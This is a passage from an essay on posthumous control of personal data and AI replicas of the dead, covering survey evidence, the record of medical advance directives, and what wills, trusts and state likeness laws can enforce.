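Most research on wishes about digital remains covers posts, accounts and messages, and does not mention replicas. Opinion on these is more divided. In surveys of Facebook users in Japan, the United States and France, an average of 50 percent wanted their posts deleted after death, 24 percent wanted them kept as a memorial and 27 percent wanted them left alone. Among Japanese users, 68 percent wanted deletion. In Trust & Will's survey, 40 percent of Americans wanted their social media accounts deleted, 20 percent wanted them preserved and 24 percent didn't care. Keeping private messages from their families was important to 32 percent and not important to 45 percent.

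Reeves, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2024), in *Data After Death*, surveyed 1,020 Australians and found that most wanted some control over how others manage their data after they die. Respondents preferred to entrust this to someone close to them or to software they could set up themselves, and ranked social media companies low.

People are more willing to share their data after death when the purpose is medical research. *A survey of individuals' willingness to share real-world data postmortem with researchers* (Hendricks-Sturrup and Lu, 2024) collected 399 usable responses in April 2021 from members of ResearchMatch, an American registry of people who volunteer for health studies. Respondents marked which of 19 kinds of data they would donate to researchers after death. About 86 percent would donate some kinds but not others, around 7 percent would donate everything, and around 7 percent would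 donate nothing.

People were most willing to donate their medical records (67 percent), followed by prescription histories (63 percent), genetic data (54 percent) and fitness tracker data (53 percent). Only 28 percent would donate their email history, and 25 percent their text messages and phone call data. So even among people who had already signed up to help researchers, three in four would not donate the kind of material that the partner uploaded. But they were thinking of scientists reading their texts, and some might have objected less to a partner.

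Hendricks-Sturrup and Lu also tested whether any traits predicted willingness to donate data. People who had used medical websites for longer were somewhat more likely to donate some data than none. This was the only statistically significant result among the several traits and comparisons they tested, and it was barely significant (p = 0.04), so it may well be due to chance.

### How many people act

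A will is the obvious place for a standing instruction, but many people don't have one. The Conversation noted in 2020 that most Australians had no conventional will, so it was unsurprising that digital wills had not caught on. The same article reported on a survey of about 200 members of the Australian Information Security Association, who had not prepared for what might happen to their own data after death even though they deal with data risks professionally.

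People approve of such instructions in principle. In a survey by the security company Kaspersky, 63 percent of respondents agreed that anyone with an online presence should specify in their will what happens to their data and accounts. Kaspersky cites identity theft as a reason to write such a will, and the company also sells protection against it.

The best figures on behavior come from Tal Morse and Michael Birnhack's 2017 survey of a representative sample of Israeli internet users. It covered the two main tools for recording such wishes, Google's Inactive Account Manager and Facebook's Legacy Contact, which let users choose in advance who may deal with their accounts. Green (2017) reports in *Survey*, a news report on the findings, that fewer than a fifth of the public knew of such tools and 6 percent had activated them. About half wanted no relative or friend to have access to their accounts,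 and about 70 percent wanted nobody to see their information on dating sites. Later figures from the same survey are less restrictive, with 36 percent refusing all access, 19 percent allowing some and 45 percent allowing everything. In both sets of figures, far more people had a preference than had recorded one.

In *The posthumous privacy paradox* (2022), Morse and Birnhack compared each person's wishes with their actions. Earlier research on living users had found a "privacy paradox", in which people claim to value their privacy and then do little to protect it. The Israeli respondents fell into three groups:

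- Some wanted privacy after death and had done nothing to secure it, so for them the paradox continued.
- Some had acted in line with their wishes.
- Some wanted to *share* their data and had made no arrangements for that. Morse and Birnhack call this the inverted privacy paradox, and earlier research had not described it.

The inverted paradox is easy to overlook if one thinks only of people like the woman with the letter. Green describes Shani Marble, whose brother had cancer and ran a public Facebook page about living with it that many other patients followed. After he died, the page vanished. Facebook told the family that it couldn't restore the page because he had been its only administrator, and let his sister manage it only after long deliberation, as a humane gesture. Presumably he would have been glad for her to have it.

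*Digital Remains and Post-mortem Privacy in the UK* (Harbinja, Morse and Edwards, 2025) reports the same pattern in a more recent survey of 1,766 British adults. People wanted control over their digital remains, but few knew of the existing tools or used them. The survey found evidence of both paradoxes.

The families who ask for help online are mostly dealing with lost access. *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?* (2026) classifies 800 public Reddit posts about digital problems around a death by the main risk in each. Data loss was the most common, with 393 posts, followed by financial loss, with 126. The researchers chose the posts for their subject and did not aim for a representative sample. Forums are also bound to undercount cases where survivors act against a dead person's wishes, such as a widower making an unwanted chatbot of his wife, because the person wronged can't post about it.

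### Why so few people write anything

Planning for death is unpleasant, and people often avoid it. *Getting Dead Set* (2022), an Australian report on attitudes to dying, lists superstition, fear, discomfort and lack of knowledge among the things that shape how people approach it. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) summarizes user studies in which people began to plan after an emotional trigger, such as a death close to them. The researcher behind the Catherine experiment adds that objecting may be harder than consenting, because a person who objects first has to picture something she would hate. If so, fewer people will leave bans than want them.

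Lack of awareness explains much of the low use of the tools, but not all of it. In the Israeli survey, 18 percent knew about them and 6 percent had used them, so about a third of those who knew had acted. Telling everyone about the tools would probably raise use to less than a third, because the people who had already heard of them were likely to be more interested. *Post-mortem privacy and digital legacy*, a British interview study, reports an "overwhelming lack of awareness" among practitioners as well as users. Vered Shavit, an Israeli blogger who had to deal with a break-in to her dead brother's email account, complained in 2017 that Google and Facebook did not publicize their own tools. She suggested that companies ask about death at sign-up and at intervals afterwards.

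Even people who find the settings may not record their wishes about how AI can use their data. Both tools are for deciding who may handle an account, and a woman can name her husband without considering whether he should be allowed to train a chatbot on its contents.

The belief that the family will know has some basis when it comes to funerals. The DeathTech Research Team's *Future Cemetery Survey 2020 Summary* (2020) reports that 83 percent of the Australians surveyed had a general or specific idea of what should happen to their body, and 71 percent of those had discussed it with others. But most of these conversations were in general terms. Only 21 percent had discussed it more extensively, even on a subject where families have had customs to fall back on for centuries.

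People may also leave no instructions because they assume their privacy will outlast them. In *The continuity principle of digital remains*, Morse and Birnhack report that eight focus groups of Israeli internet users broadly agreed that the privacy a person kept in life should continue after death. Someone who takes that for granted may see no need to write it down, just as people don't leave instructions forbidding their friends to read their diaries. But grieving survivors may not share the assumption. A survey of Japanese university students found that they wanted to keep the data of people close to them but have their own erased. A family with these preferences would, without any ill will, keep data that the dead person wanted erased.

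### What a survey answer is worth

Answering a survey question takes very little effort. Respondents in the Catherine experiment spent an average of five minutes on the whole questionnaire, and many had probably never thought about the subject before. In the Japanese survey, many respondents who wanted companies to delete their accounts automatically after death also chose uses that would require keeping the data, so an executor could not carry out both answers. The researchers concluded that people had answered each question separately.

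Answers in favor may also overstate what people will do. Eternime, a start-up that offered to build a digital clone from a person's data for use after death, failed to attract enough customers and had suspended its service by 2022. Morse (2024) observes that technologies designed for interacting with the dead had so far failed, while mourners adapted ordinary online channels to the same purpose. This may have changed as chatbots improved, but the one in three millennials who want to be preserved with AI would not necessarily pay for it.

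Objections to a chatbot of somebody else are also weak evidence, because people may feel differently once that person has died. Most of the Ontarians who would not want a partner turned into a chatbot presumably had a living partner or none. Joshua Barbeau made a chatbot of his fiancée after she died.

Surveys estimate proportions, so they help in choosing a general rule for people who left no instructions, but they are weak evidence of what any one of those people wanted. If 59 percent of people oppose their own resurrection, a provider that assumes every customer would refuse will be wrong about more than a quarter of them, and one that assumes every customer would consent will be wrong about twice as many.

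The absence of an instruction is also weak evidence of what a person wanted. Suppose that 59 percent of people are opposed, 28 percent are in favor, and only 6 percent of each group leave written instructions, which is the Israeli rate for account settings. Among the people who left nothing, about 58 percent would be opposed, almost the same share as in the whole population. Silence would be informative only if one side wrote much more often than the other. At present rates, a company that treats silence as permission has almost no evidence for doing so.

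A written instruction is much stronger evidence, partly because so few people write one. The woman had to think about her death, learn that chatbots of the dead exist, decide she minded, and put the letter with her will. People with mild preferences mostly don't take all these steps, so the few instructions that reach providers are a poor guide to what everyone else wants. They will come disproportionately from people with strong views, good information or a lawyer.

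None of these surveys asked respondents to choose between a text chatbot and a talking video, between a replica for one grieving partner and one for the public, or between keeping a replica for a year and keeping it forever. The single sentence in her letter doesn't answer those questions directly either, but it can help settle them because it gives her executor her own words, the date she wrote them and the talking videos that had upset her at the time.

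## What medical advance directives show about instructions written for later

The woman with the letter wants to control what happens when she can no longer speak for herself, in circumstances she can only guess at. Patients have tried to do the same since the 1970s with advance directives, documents that state what medical care a person wants, or who should decide, once they can no longer say. A living will states wishes about treatment, and a durable power of attorney for health care names a surrogate to decide on the patient's behalf. In the United States, the Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 requires medical institutions to tell patients about advance directives. Researchers have spent decades studying what happens to these documents, and many have been disappointed.

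In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) called for an end to programs that urge everyone to sign a living will. For a living will to work, they argued, a person has to write one, know what she will want, and say it clearly. The document then has to reach the people making the decisions, and they have to understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider thought living wills failed at every one of these points.

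### Writing one

Fagerlin and Schneider put the share of Americans with a living will at roughly 18 percent. *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive* (2017) pooled 150 studies covering 795,909 people and found that 29.3 percent had a living will and 36.7 percent had a directive of any kind. Directives were only slightly more common among patients with chronic illnesses (about 38 percent) than among healthy adults (33 percent). In *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (2025), Lin and Horowitz surveyed 8,750 American adults for the Pew Research Center, and 31 percent said they had a living will or health care directive. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the share of adults with a directive seems to have stayed near a third for over a decade.

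Age matters much more. In the Pew survey, 64 percent of people in their 70s had such a document, as did about eight in ten of those in their 80s or older. People seem to write one when they can picture needing it. Rates among older people aren't this high everywhere, though. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports a rate of only 11.1 percent. Writing instructions in old age also wouldn't help much with replicas, because someone can die at 23, as Jessica Pereira did, and leave behind years of messages.

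Some patients write nothing because they would rather leave the decision to others. In SUPPORT, a large study of seriously ill patients in five American teaching hospitals, 78 percent wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, even if it differed from their own preference. Some people who leave no instructions about chatbots probably also trust their survivors to decide.

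### Knowing what one will want

A living will written in good health predicts what the writer will want when very ill, and people predict their own wants badly. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an analysis of eleven studies in which almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years. People also have trouble noticing that their views have changed, so they are unlikely to update the document. The writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had polio and cancer, described how illness leads people to accept less: "you'd be amazed at how little you're willing to settle for."

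*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies, in which 5,711 patients answered the same questions at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. This may overstate the instability, because the reviewers took the highest figure when a study gave several. They also counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, so the rate can only rise as researchers ask more often. It rose by about seven percentage points for each extra round of questions, and some of that is probably noise. A few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which lowers the figures. Discussing and documenting wishes beforehand did not clearly make them more stable.

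It is unclear whether broad values are more stable than decisions about particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* describes frail older people who rated six priorities three times over 24 weeks. At least 80 percent were consistent about the importance of five of them, including comfort and independence, but only 61 percent were consistent about extending life. Murali and colleagues, however, found that overall goals changed about as often as wishes about specific treatments. A letter that explains a person's values would therefore not necessarily stay accurate longer than one that sets rules.

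### The option already marked on the form

What people write also depends on the form they are given. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, randomly gave 132 patients with incurable chest diseases one of three real directives. All three offered the same choices, but one had an X already marking care aimed at comfort, another had an X marking care aimed at extending life, and the third had no marks. Patients could cross out the X and choose something else.

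Among the 94 patients who completed the form, 77 percent chose comfort when it was already marked, 61 percent when nothing was marked, and 43 percent when they had to cross out life extension first. An investigator then phoned them, explained how the forms differed, and offered them the chance to change their answers, but none changed a decision about treatment. Halpern and colleagues took this as a sign that patients may have no deep-seated preferences about such care. That goes a little far, since 43 percent of the patients who found life extension already marked crossed it out and chose comfort.

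Other studies have found the same effect. In a larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), the three shares among the 264 patients who returned valid forms were 64, 50 and 38 percent. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports that 66 percent of Chinese cancer patients kept life-extending care when it was pre-selected, while 37 percent chose it on a comparable form with nothing pre-selected.

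If a company's sign-up page has a box allowing relatives to create an AI version of the customer, the company will therefore collect far more permissions by ticking the box in advance than by leaving it empty. Halpern's patients were making decisions about their own deaths, and a nurse had explained the form to them. New customers click through in seconds and have probably thought less about the question, so a pre-ticked box may well influence them more.

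### Saying it clearly

Schneider has asked people what their living wills say. The usual answer, in full, is "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

The earliest advance directive forms stated general wishes that gave doctors very little guidance. Drafters responded with detailed questionnaires, which required people to answer more questions than they could understand. They then tried the "values history", a long statement of the patient's beliefs from which doctors were supposed to work out what to do. Fagerlin and Schneider argue that each attempt to fix one fault brought back another.

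Few directives contain anything a doctor can act on. *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?* (Teno, Licks and colleagues, 1997) covers 688 directives from the records of the 4,804 patients in the second phase of SUPPORT. Two thirds were powers of attorney. Only 36 gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and only 22 of those refused it in the patient's actual situation. *To bill or not to bill* reports a similar problem in German nursing homes, where a substantial share of directives and related documents still lack meaningful content, including some produced by funded planning services.

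Plainer forms do help. *Virtual, Nurse-Led Early Primary Palliative Care Intervention (ELICIT) for Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes a directive written as a letter at a fifth-grade reading level and tested in a large randomized trial. Participants said it was easier to read and better reflected what mattered to them. When patients and their surrogates filled it in together, they mostly settled disagreements in favor of the patient's original wishes.

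Even a clear instruction may not fit the situation that arises. Someone who refuses a ventilator with lung cancer in mind may later need one for a few days to get through a treatable heart problem. Fagerlin and Schneider explain that ordinary wills do better because most people have little property and few plausible heirs, and because lawyers have spent centuries working out phrases with predictable meanings. When a will is still unclear, courts apply standard rules. The phrase "AI version of me" has no such legal history.

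### Reaching the people who decide

About 62 percent of patients with a living will never gave it to their doctor, by one estimate that Fagerlin and Schneider cite. Another team checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission. Only 26 percent of the charts recorded it accurately, and 16 percent contained the form itself. These figures date from the 1990s, and electronic records may have improved them since.

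Telling the family is not a sure substitute for a written directive. In the Pew survey, 66 percent of parents aged 65 or older said they had shared their wishes about medical care with their adult children, but only 50 percent of adults under 65 with parents that age said a parent had done so. The two groups came from different families, which may explain part of the gap. Parents may also remember these conversations better than their children do.

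Hospitals at least know who their patient is and often have a relative to ask, while a chatbot company that receives a file of text messages may not know whose they are.

### Being followed

SUPPORT was a two-phase study that tried to get hospitals to follow patients' wishes. In the first phase, Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, observed 4,301 patients and found that only 47 percent of doctors knew when their patients preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In the second phase, they randomly assigned groups of doctors either to continue as usual or to receive estimates of each patient's chances of survival and help from a trained nurse, who met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to learn the patient's wishes and plan ahead.

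The SUPPORT intervention made almost no difference. Among patients assigned a nurse, 40 percent discussed CPR with their doctor, compared with 37 percent in the other group. Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes improved slightly if at all, and both groups spent about as long in intensive care. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists eleven possible explanations, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses and that improving decisions patient by patient is the wrong way to change hospital care.

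Teno and colleagues found that nine of the 22 patients who had clearly refused treatment received care that matched their instructions, and two others may have changed their minds. Doctors did not seem to be defying the directives. According to Fagerlin and Schneider, Teno's work showed that doctors and families waited to apply a directive until the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill", when more treatment looked pointless anyway.

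Silveira and colleagues (2010) found more encouraging evidence in *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death*, using interviews with people who could answer on behalf of 3,746 Americans who died aged 60 or older. About 30 percent of the dead had needed a treatment decision when they could no longer make it themselves, and two thirds of these had a directive. Among patients with directives, 83 percent of those who requested limited care received it, as did 97 percent of those who requested comfort care. Five of the ten who wanted everything possible got it. But the interviewees were recalling both the wishes and the care, and may have remembered them as matching when they did not. Most of the patients had also asked for less treatment, which is easy to grant once doctors no longer expect a cure.

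Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and effectiveness of advance care planning in hospitalized older adults*, reviewed 11 studies of heart failure patients and found that planning ahead raised the share who chose and received hospice care. But in the larger of the two American trials of pre-marked forms, the forms changed what patients chose but not where they died or how many days they spent out of hospital. Writing a wish down probably does some good, but much less than its supporters hoped.

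How much a living will helps also depends on who reads it. Fagerlin and Schneider describe an experiment in which surrogates, mostly spouses and children, predicted patients' wishes correctly about 70 percent of the time. Surrogates who could consult the living will did no better. In a similar study, the document didn't help patients' regular doctors either, but emergency doctors who had never met the patients made better predictions with it. A chatbot company, like those emergency doctors, knows nothing about the woman, so even one sentence from her is useful. Her partner may learn less from the letter, because he already has his own idea of what she would have wanted.

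### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

Fagerlin and Schneider set aside the question of whether people should be able to bind their later selves at all. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about this in the 1990s. Their main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her said she read mysteries without keeping her place and painted the same picture over and over. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

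In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin imagined that Margo, a contented woman with Alzheimer's, had years earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had the disease. Following it could mean letting her die of something curable.

Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should follow her advance directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a sunny afternoon, from critical interests, which are interests in living the kind of life one believes to be good. Margo could no longer think about her critical interests, but he held that she still had them, because it was still her life and a bad ending could spoil it by her own standards. He also argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Since Margo had lost that ability, he concluded that her present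 wishes could not cancel a decision she had made while she had it.

Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people see their lives as a story that needs a fitting end, and thought many take things as they come. People who sign advance directives usually know little about what dementia is like for the person who has it, and by the time they experience it, they can no longer reconsider. Above all, the woman with dementia was enjoying her life, and Dresser thought her present interests should come before her earlier plans. In other work Dresser went further, drawing on Parfit's ideas about personal identity to suggest that if almost nothing connects the patient's mind to the signer's, the document might be one person's order about somebody else's life.

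They disagree most about whether something can be good for Margo when it goes against everything she now feels and wants. Dworkin's view seems right for a person who held her convictions about dementia throughout her life, but much less convincing for someone who ticked a box on a lawyer's form.

### What death changes

Dresser's strongest objection no longer applies once the woman has died, because she has no good days left for the letter to cut short. Unless she had dementia herself, there is also little doubt that the person who signed the letter was the person who died. Someone who would treat Margo can therefore still think the partner should obey the letter. This doesn't prove the letter binds him, since a hedonist will say that nothing can matter to the woman any more.

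A deadbot can make it look as if the later self has returned. If the partner asks the chatbot whether she minds, it might reply that she was wrong to worry and is glad to be talking to him. But the program has only produced a likely answer from her old messages and his question. She has not changed her mind, and the letter is still her last statement on the subject.

The woman is also ignorant about the future, but in a different way. Patients go wrong largely because they misjudge how illness will feel. She won't feel anything, so that mistake matters much less, but she can still misjudge how other people will feel, for instance whether a chatbot would comfort her partner or keep him from moving on.

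She also has to guess about the technology, and here she may be worse off than a patient. Someone signing a living will can ask a doctor what ventilators and CPR involve, but nobody in 2013, when LivesOn promised to keep tweeting for the dead, could have seen the generative systems of ten years later. A sick patient who can still speak can revoke the form after seeing her situation, but the woman can't revoke her letter once she is dead. The letter may also have to last much longer, because a living will no longer applies after the patient dies, while the woman's messages can be copied for as long as anybody keeps them.

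How much this matters depends on the instruction. Conditions such as "for the family only, and for one year" rely on details that may make little sense later, while a flat ban requires less guessing. Fagerlin and Schneider themselves made an exception for patients whose preferences are "specific, strong, and delineable", and a refusal of all AI versions comes closer to that standard than most living wills do. It is also easier to tell when the letter applies, because doctors seldom disagree about whether a patient is dead, though they do disagree about whether one is dying.

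### Why medicine turned to naming a person

Fagerlin and Schneider recommended that patients who want to control their future care name someone in a durable power of attorney. Choosing one trusted person is simpler and more familiar than choosing among treatments for unknown illnesses. The form is short and cheap, and it mostly formalizes what families already do. Most importantly, the surrogate will know the diagnosis and can question the doctors, which the patient could not do years in advance. Murali and colleagues similarly urged doctors in 2025 to prepare patients and families to make decisions in the moment instead of relying on wishes written earlier.

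The case for surrogates rests more on reasoning than on trials, and Fagerlin and Schneider say only that surrogates "probably" improve decisions. Surrogates often misjudge what patients want, so some researchers hope to predict patients' preferences with AI. Hospitals may also listen to the wrong person. In one study of 39 patients who could no longer decide and had a directive in their record, 30 had decisions made by someone other than the person they had appointed.

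For replicas, a named person could judge whether a product that did not exist when the woman wrote her letter counts as an AI version, and tell the company. But choosing that person takes more care than in medicine. Fagerlin and Schneider note that surrogates may follow their own preferences, or an urgent desire to keep the patient alive. The woman's natural choice would be her partner, but he wants the chatbot. She would do better to name a sister or friend who has no wish to talk to it. She should also name a successor, because this person might have to serve for decades, while a medical surrogate may serve for a few weeks.

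Some medical forms let people name a surrogate and also write instructions. Fagerlin and Schneider were unimpressed, since written instructions have the same faults wherever people write them. The combination makes more sense for replicas, because strangers run the services. Written instructions help strangers most, and the surrogate can deal with whatever the instructions did not foresee.

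## What a will and the law on likeness can control

If the woman names her sister to look after her wishes, someone will at least try to carry them out. The law determines whether the sister can make the partner or the company comply, but wills and the statutes on likeness both cover less than most people would expect.

### What a will does

A will transfers a person's property at death and names an executor to carry this out. Courts are strict about a will's form because its writer is no longer alive to confirm it. England and most American states require a signed document and two witnesses, and roughly half of the states also accept an unwitnessed will in the writer's own handwriting. Keeping the woman's letter in the same drawer as her will doesn't make it part of the will. In many states she could have included it by adding one sentence to the will, because a will can adopt a separate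 document that already exists and that it clearly identifies. New York's courts generally don't allow this.

The wording matters too. If she had written "I hope nobody makes a chatbot of me", a court would probably treat it as a request that her executor is free to ignore. "Nobody may" sounds like an order, but an order in a will usually has to concern property to be binding. In National Magazine's *The right to stay dead*, a Canadian estates litigator says a will disposes of "everything you own, nothing you are". In *Williams v Williams*, an English case of 1882, a man had directed his executors to give his body to a friend, who was to burn it. The executors buried him instead. The friend had the body dug up and cremated, then sued the estate for her expenses and lost. The court held that nobody owns a corpse, so nobody can dispose of one by will. Many American states have since passed laws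 that let people decide what happens to their bodies, but in many places the court's reasoning still applies to likeness.

The woman can still leave her phone, laptop and diaries to her sister, or order her executor to destroy them. She also owns the copyright in what she wrote. The person who receives a letter owns the paper, but the writer keeps the right to copy the words. J. D. Salinger used this right in 1987 to stop a biographer from quoting his unpublished letters, although their recipients had given them to university libraries. If the woman left her copyright to her sister, the sister could argue that the partner infringed it by uploading the messages. He might answer that this private copying is fair use, which American law permits without the owner's consent, and it is hard to predict who would win. A chatbot that writes in her manner might not reproduce any of her sentences. If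 her will leaves everything to him, he inherits the copyright too, and nobody else could sue him for infringing it.

She could also attach a condition to a gift. For example, she could leave him the house unless he makes a chatbot of her, in which case the house would go to her sister. Courts enforce many conditions like this if they are clear and lawful. But the sister would have to prove that he made a chatbot he may use only in private, and if she succeeded, he would lose the house but could keep the chatbot.

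### Orders to an AI agent, contracts and trusts

Someone who doubts that people will follow her instructions might prefer to leave them with software. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, under the principal's control. An agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), a borrower had given his lender a power of attorney to sell the borrower's shares in two ships if he didn't repay the loan. The borrower died still owing the money. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court held that his death had ended the power, because the lender would have been acting in the name of a man who could no longer act.

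The rule that an agent's authority ends when the principal dies still makes sense, because a dead principal can't correct or dismiss an agent, and the property now belongs to an estate whose executor answers to the heirs and the court. Even a durable power of attorney, which continues after a person loses mental capacity, ends at death.

An AI agent has less standing than the lender did, because the law treats software as a tool that somebody uses. Suppose the professional whose email agent keeps answering after she dies had told it to carry on for a year. The program may well do so, but its messages no longer have anyone's authority behind them, and the executor can switch it off. Modern rules often protect people who deal with an agent before they learn of the principal's death, so a client who accepted a fee the email agent quoted the morning after she died might try to hold the estate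 to it. An order given to an AI agent therefore lasts about as long as the executor and the provider allow.

When someone dies, most of their rights under a contract pass to their estate, except those that depend on their own work. If a woman pays a company for a replica of herself under a contract that lets only her family use it, and the company shows it to investors after her death, her executor can sue. But the contract binds only the company that signed it. Damages would also depend on what the estate had lost, which may be nothing, so the executor would do better to ask for a court order that the company stop. Executors usually finish their work within a few years, and after that the heirs have to care enough to sue.

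A trust offers stronger protection. Its creator hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries on the creator's terms, and a court can remove a trustee who ignores them. The woman could put her copyright and any rights in her likeness into a trust and forbid the trustee to license an AI version of her. A trust whose only purpose was to prevent deadbots would have no beneficiary to complain if the trustee did nothing, and courts used to refuse to enforce most trusts of this sort for that reason. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, allows them for up to 21 years and lets the creator name somebody to enforce them. Few people who aren't famous will pay for a trust to enforce one sentence about chatbots.

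### Limits on the dead hand

Courts have never given owners unlimited control over their property after death. Dead-hand control, the power of past owners to bind the living through wills and trusts, has traditionally been limited to roughly one generation beyond the lives of people already born, though many American states have loosened this limit. Courts also sometimes refuse to carry out an owner's instruction because of what it would destroy.

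The best-known example is *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975). Louise Johnston's will directed her executor to tear down her house in St. Louis, sell the empty lot and add the money to the rest of her estate. She gave no reason. The house and land were worth about $40,000, and after the cost of demolition the estate would have received about $650. Neighbors sued, partly because the gap in the street would lower the value of their own homes. A divided Missouri appeals court stopped the demolition. It reasoned that living owners seldom wreck their own houses because they would bear the loss, but only the courts can restrain someone who gives the order in a will.

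The law professor Lior Strahilevitz criticized this reasoning in *The Right to Destroy* (2005). An owner can sell the right to take over her house when she dies and keep living there until then. If she turns that money down so that the house can be demolished, she bears the loss during her lifetime. Strahilevitz also thought destruction can serve good ends. People write more freely when they know they can have their drafts and letters burned, so a rule that saves every manuscript may mean that fewer are written.

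A court following *Eyerman* would probably enforce the woman's instruction even without his argument. Her ban on chatbots destroys nothing. Deleting her messages does destroy something, but they have almost no market value, and their loss doesn't make anybody else's messages worth less. Her partner has a better objection than the neighbors in *Eyerman* did, because he would lose something he values, though he still has his own copies. The case is a greater threat to the instructions of celebrities, whose refusals can cost their heirs a fortune.

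### Robin Williams's restriction

The actor and comedian Robin Williams died in August 2014. According to court filings that came to light in 2015, his trust passed the rights to his name, signature, photograph and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity his representatives had set up. It also barred the use of those rights for 25 years after his death, until August 2039. Commentators at the time took this to rule out advertisements, holograms and inserting a digital Williams into new films.

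Lawyers also suspected a tax motive. The American tax authorities were then fighting Michael Jackson's estate over the value of his image, and an image that nobody may exploit for 25 years is worth less. Williams may have had both reasons. California already treated a dead celebrity's likeness as property, so he could give it to an owner that had to refuse to exploit it. This was safer than a request to his family, which would have depended on their goodwill.

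Robin Williams's restriction on the use of his likeness binds only whoever holds the rights. To stop a stranger from making AI videos of him, the holder would have to find and sue that person. In October 2025, his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her such videos.

### State laws on likeness

Williams could do this because of the right of publicity, which in parts of the United States is the right to control commercial use of a person's identity. In some states it outlasts death. States designed it to stop companies from putting a film star's face on a coffee mug without paying, and several have recently extended it to digital replicas. The table compares the replica rules in three states and in the bill Congress has been considering.

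| Law | Who is covered | Restricted replicas | How long after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 50-f | Performers who lived in the state when they died and whose identity had commercial value | Those in audiovisual works, sound recordings and live music | 40 years |
| California, AB 1836 | Anyone whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it | Those in expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings | 70 years |
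| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | Those that someone makes available to the public | 10 years, then until commercial use lapses |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Everyone | Those that someone makes available to the public | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if public use continues |

New York's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* has two rules. The first, an older kind of protection, forbids unauthorized use of a dead person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on merchandise or in advertising. It covers anyone who lived in New York at death and whose identity had commercial value, including people who became famous only because of their death. The second rule, on digital replicas, is narrower in one way, because it protects only people who made a living by acting, singing, dancing or playing an instrument.

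Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to the replica rule on December 11, 2025, and it took effect immediately, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) shows the earlier wording, which applied only to a dead performer who appeared as a fictional character in a scripted work or in a live performance of music. The use also had to be likely to make the public think the heirs had approved, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and advertising was enough to avoid liability. The amendment removed the disclaimer defense, added sound recordings, and dropped an exemption for new recordings that imitate a performer's voice. But it also limited liability to people who knew that they were using a replica and that the right holder hadn't authorized it. The injured party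 can claim $2,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the profits and possibly punitive damages.

The exceptions are broad, covering parody, commentary, news, documentaries and docudramas. They also cover representing a dead performer as themself, with "some degree of fictionalization", except in live music. A deadbot represents a person as themself and makes up what they say, so a company could plausibly claim this exemption even for a talking replica of a Broadway star.

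Consent comes from whoever received the right by contract, trust or will, and otherwise from the relatives who inherit it, acting through holders of at least 51 percent. If the right was never transferred and no relative survives, it ends. Successors must also register their claim with the secretary of state, and they can't sue over anything that happened before they registered. Ochoa, in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, points out that the law protects only people who died on or after May 29, 2021, a limit that appears only in an uncodified part of the original law. That limit alone would have excluded Jessica Pereira, even if she had been a New York actress.

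The amendment could also face a federal challenge. On the day Hochul signed it, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with his plan for a single, light national framework. In *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images*, Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic thought the administration might treat likeness rights as outside the order.

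**California.** California protects celebrities against use in advertising and on products for 70 years after their death, but it used to exempt films and other expressive works. AB 1836, in force since January 2025, removed that exemption for digital replicas. Anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without consent owes at least $10,000. The exceptions resemble New York's, but a biographical or documentary use is not exempt if it gives the false impression that the person took part. The power to consent again belongs to whoever received the right, or else to close family.

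Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone, famous or not, and its definition of a person's voice includes simulations. A person can be liable for knowingly making someone's voice or likeness available to the public without permission, even if they aren't selling anything. The act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorization. For a dead person, the authorization comes from the executor, heirs or others who inherited the right. They hold the right for ten years, and after that they lose it if they don't use it commercially for two years.

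### Denmark, China and Canada

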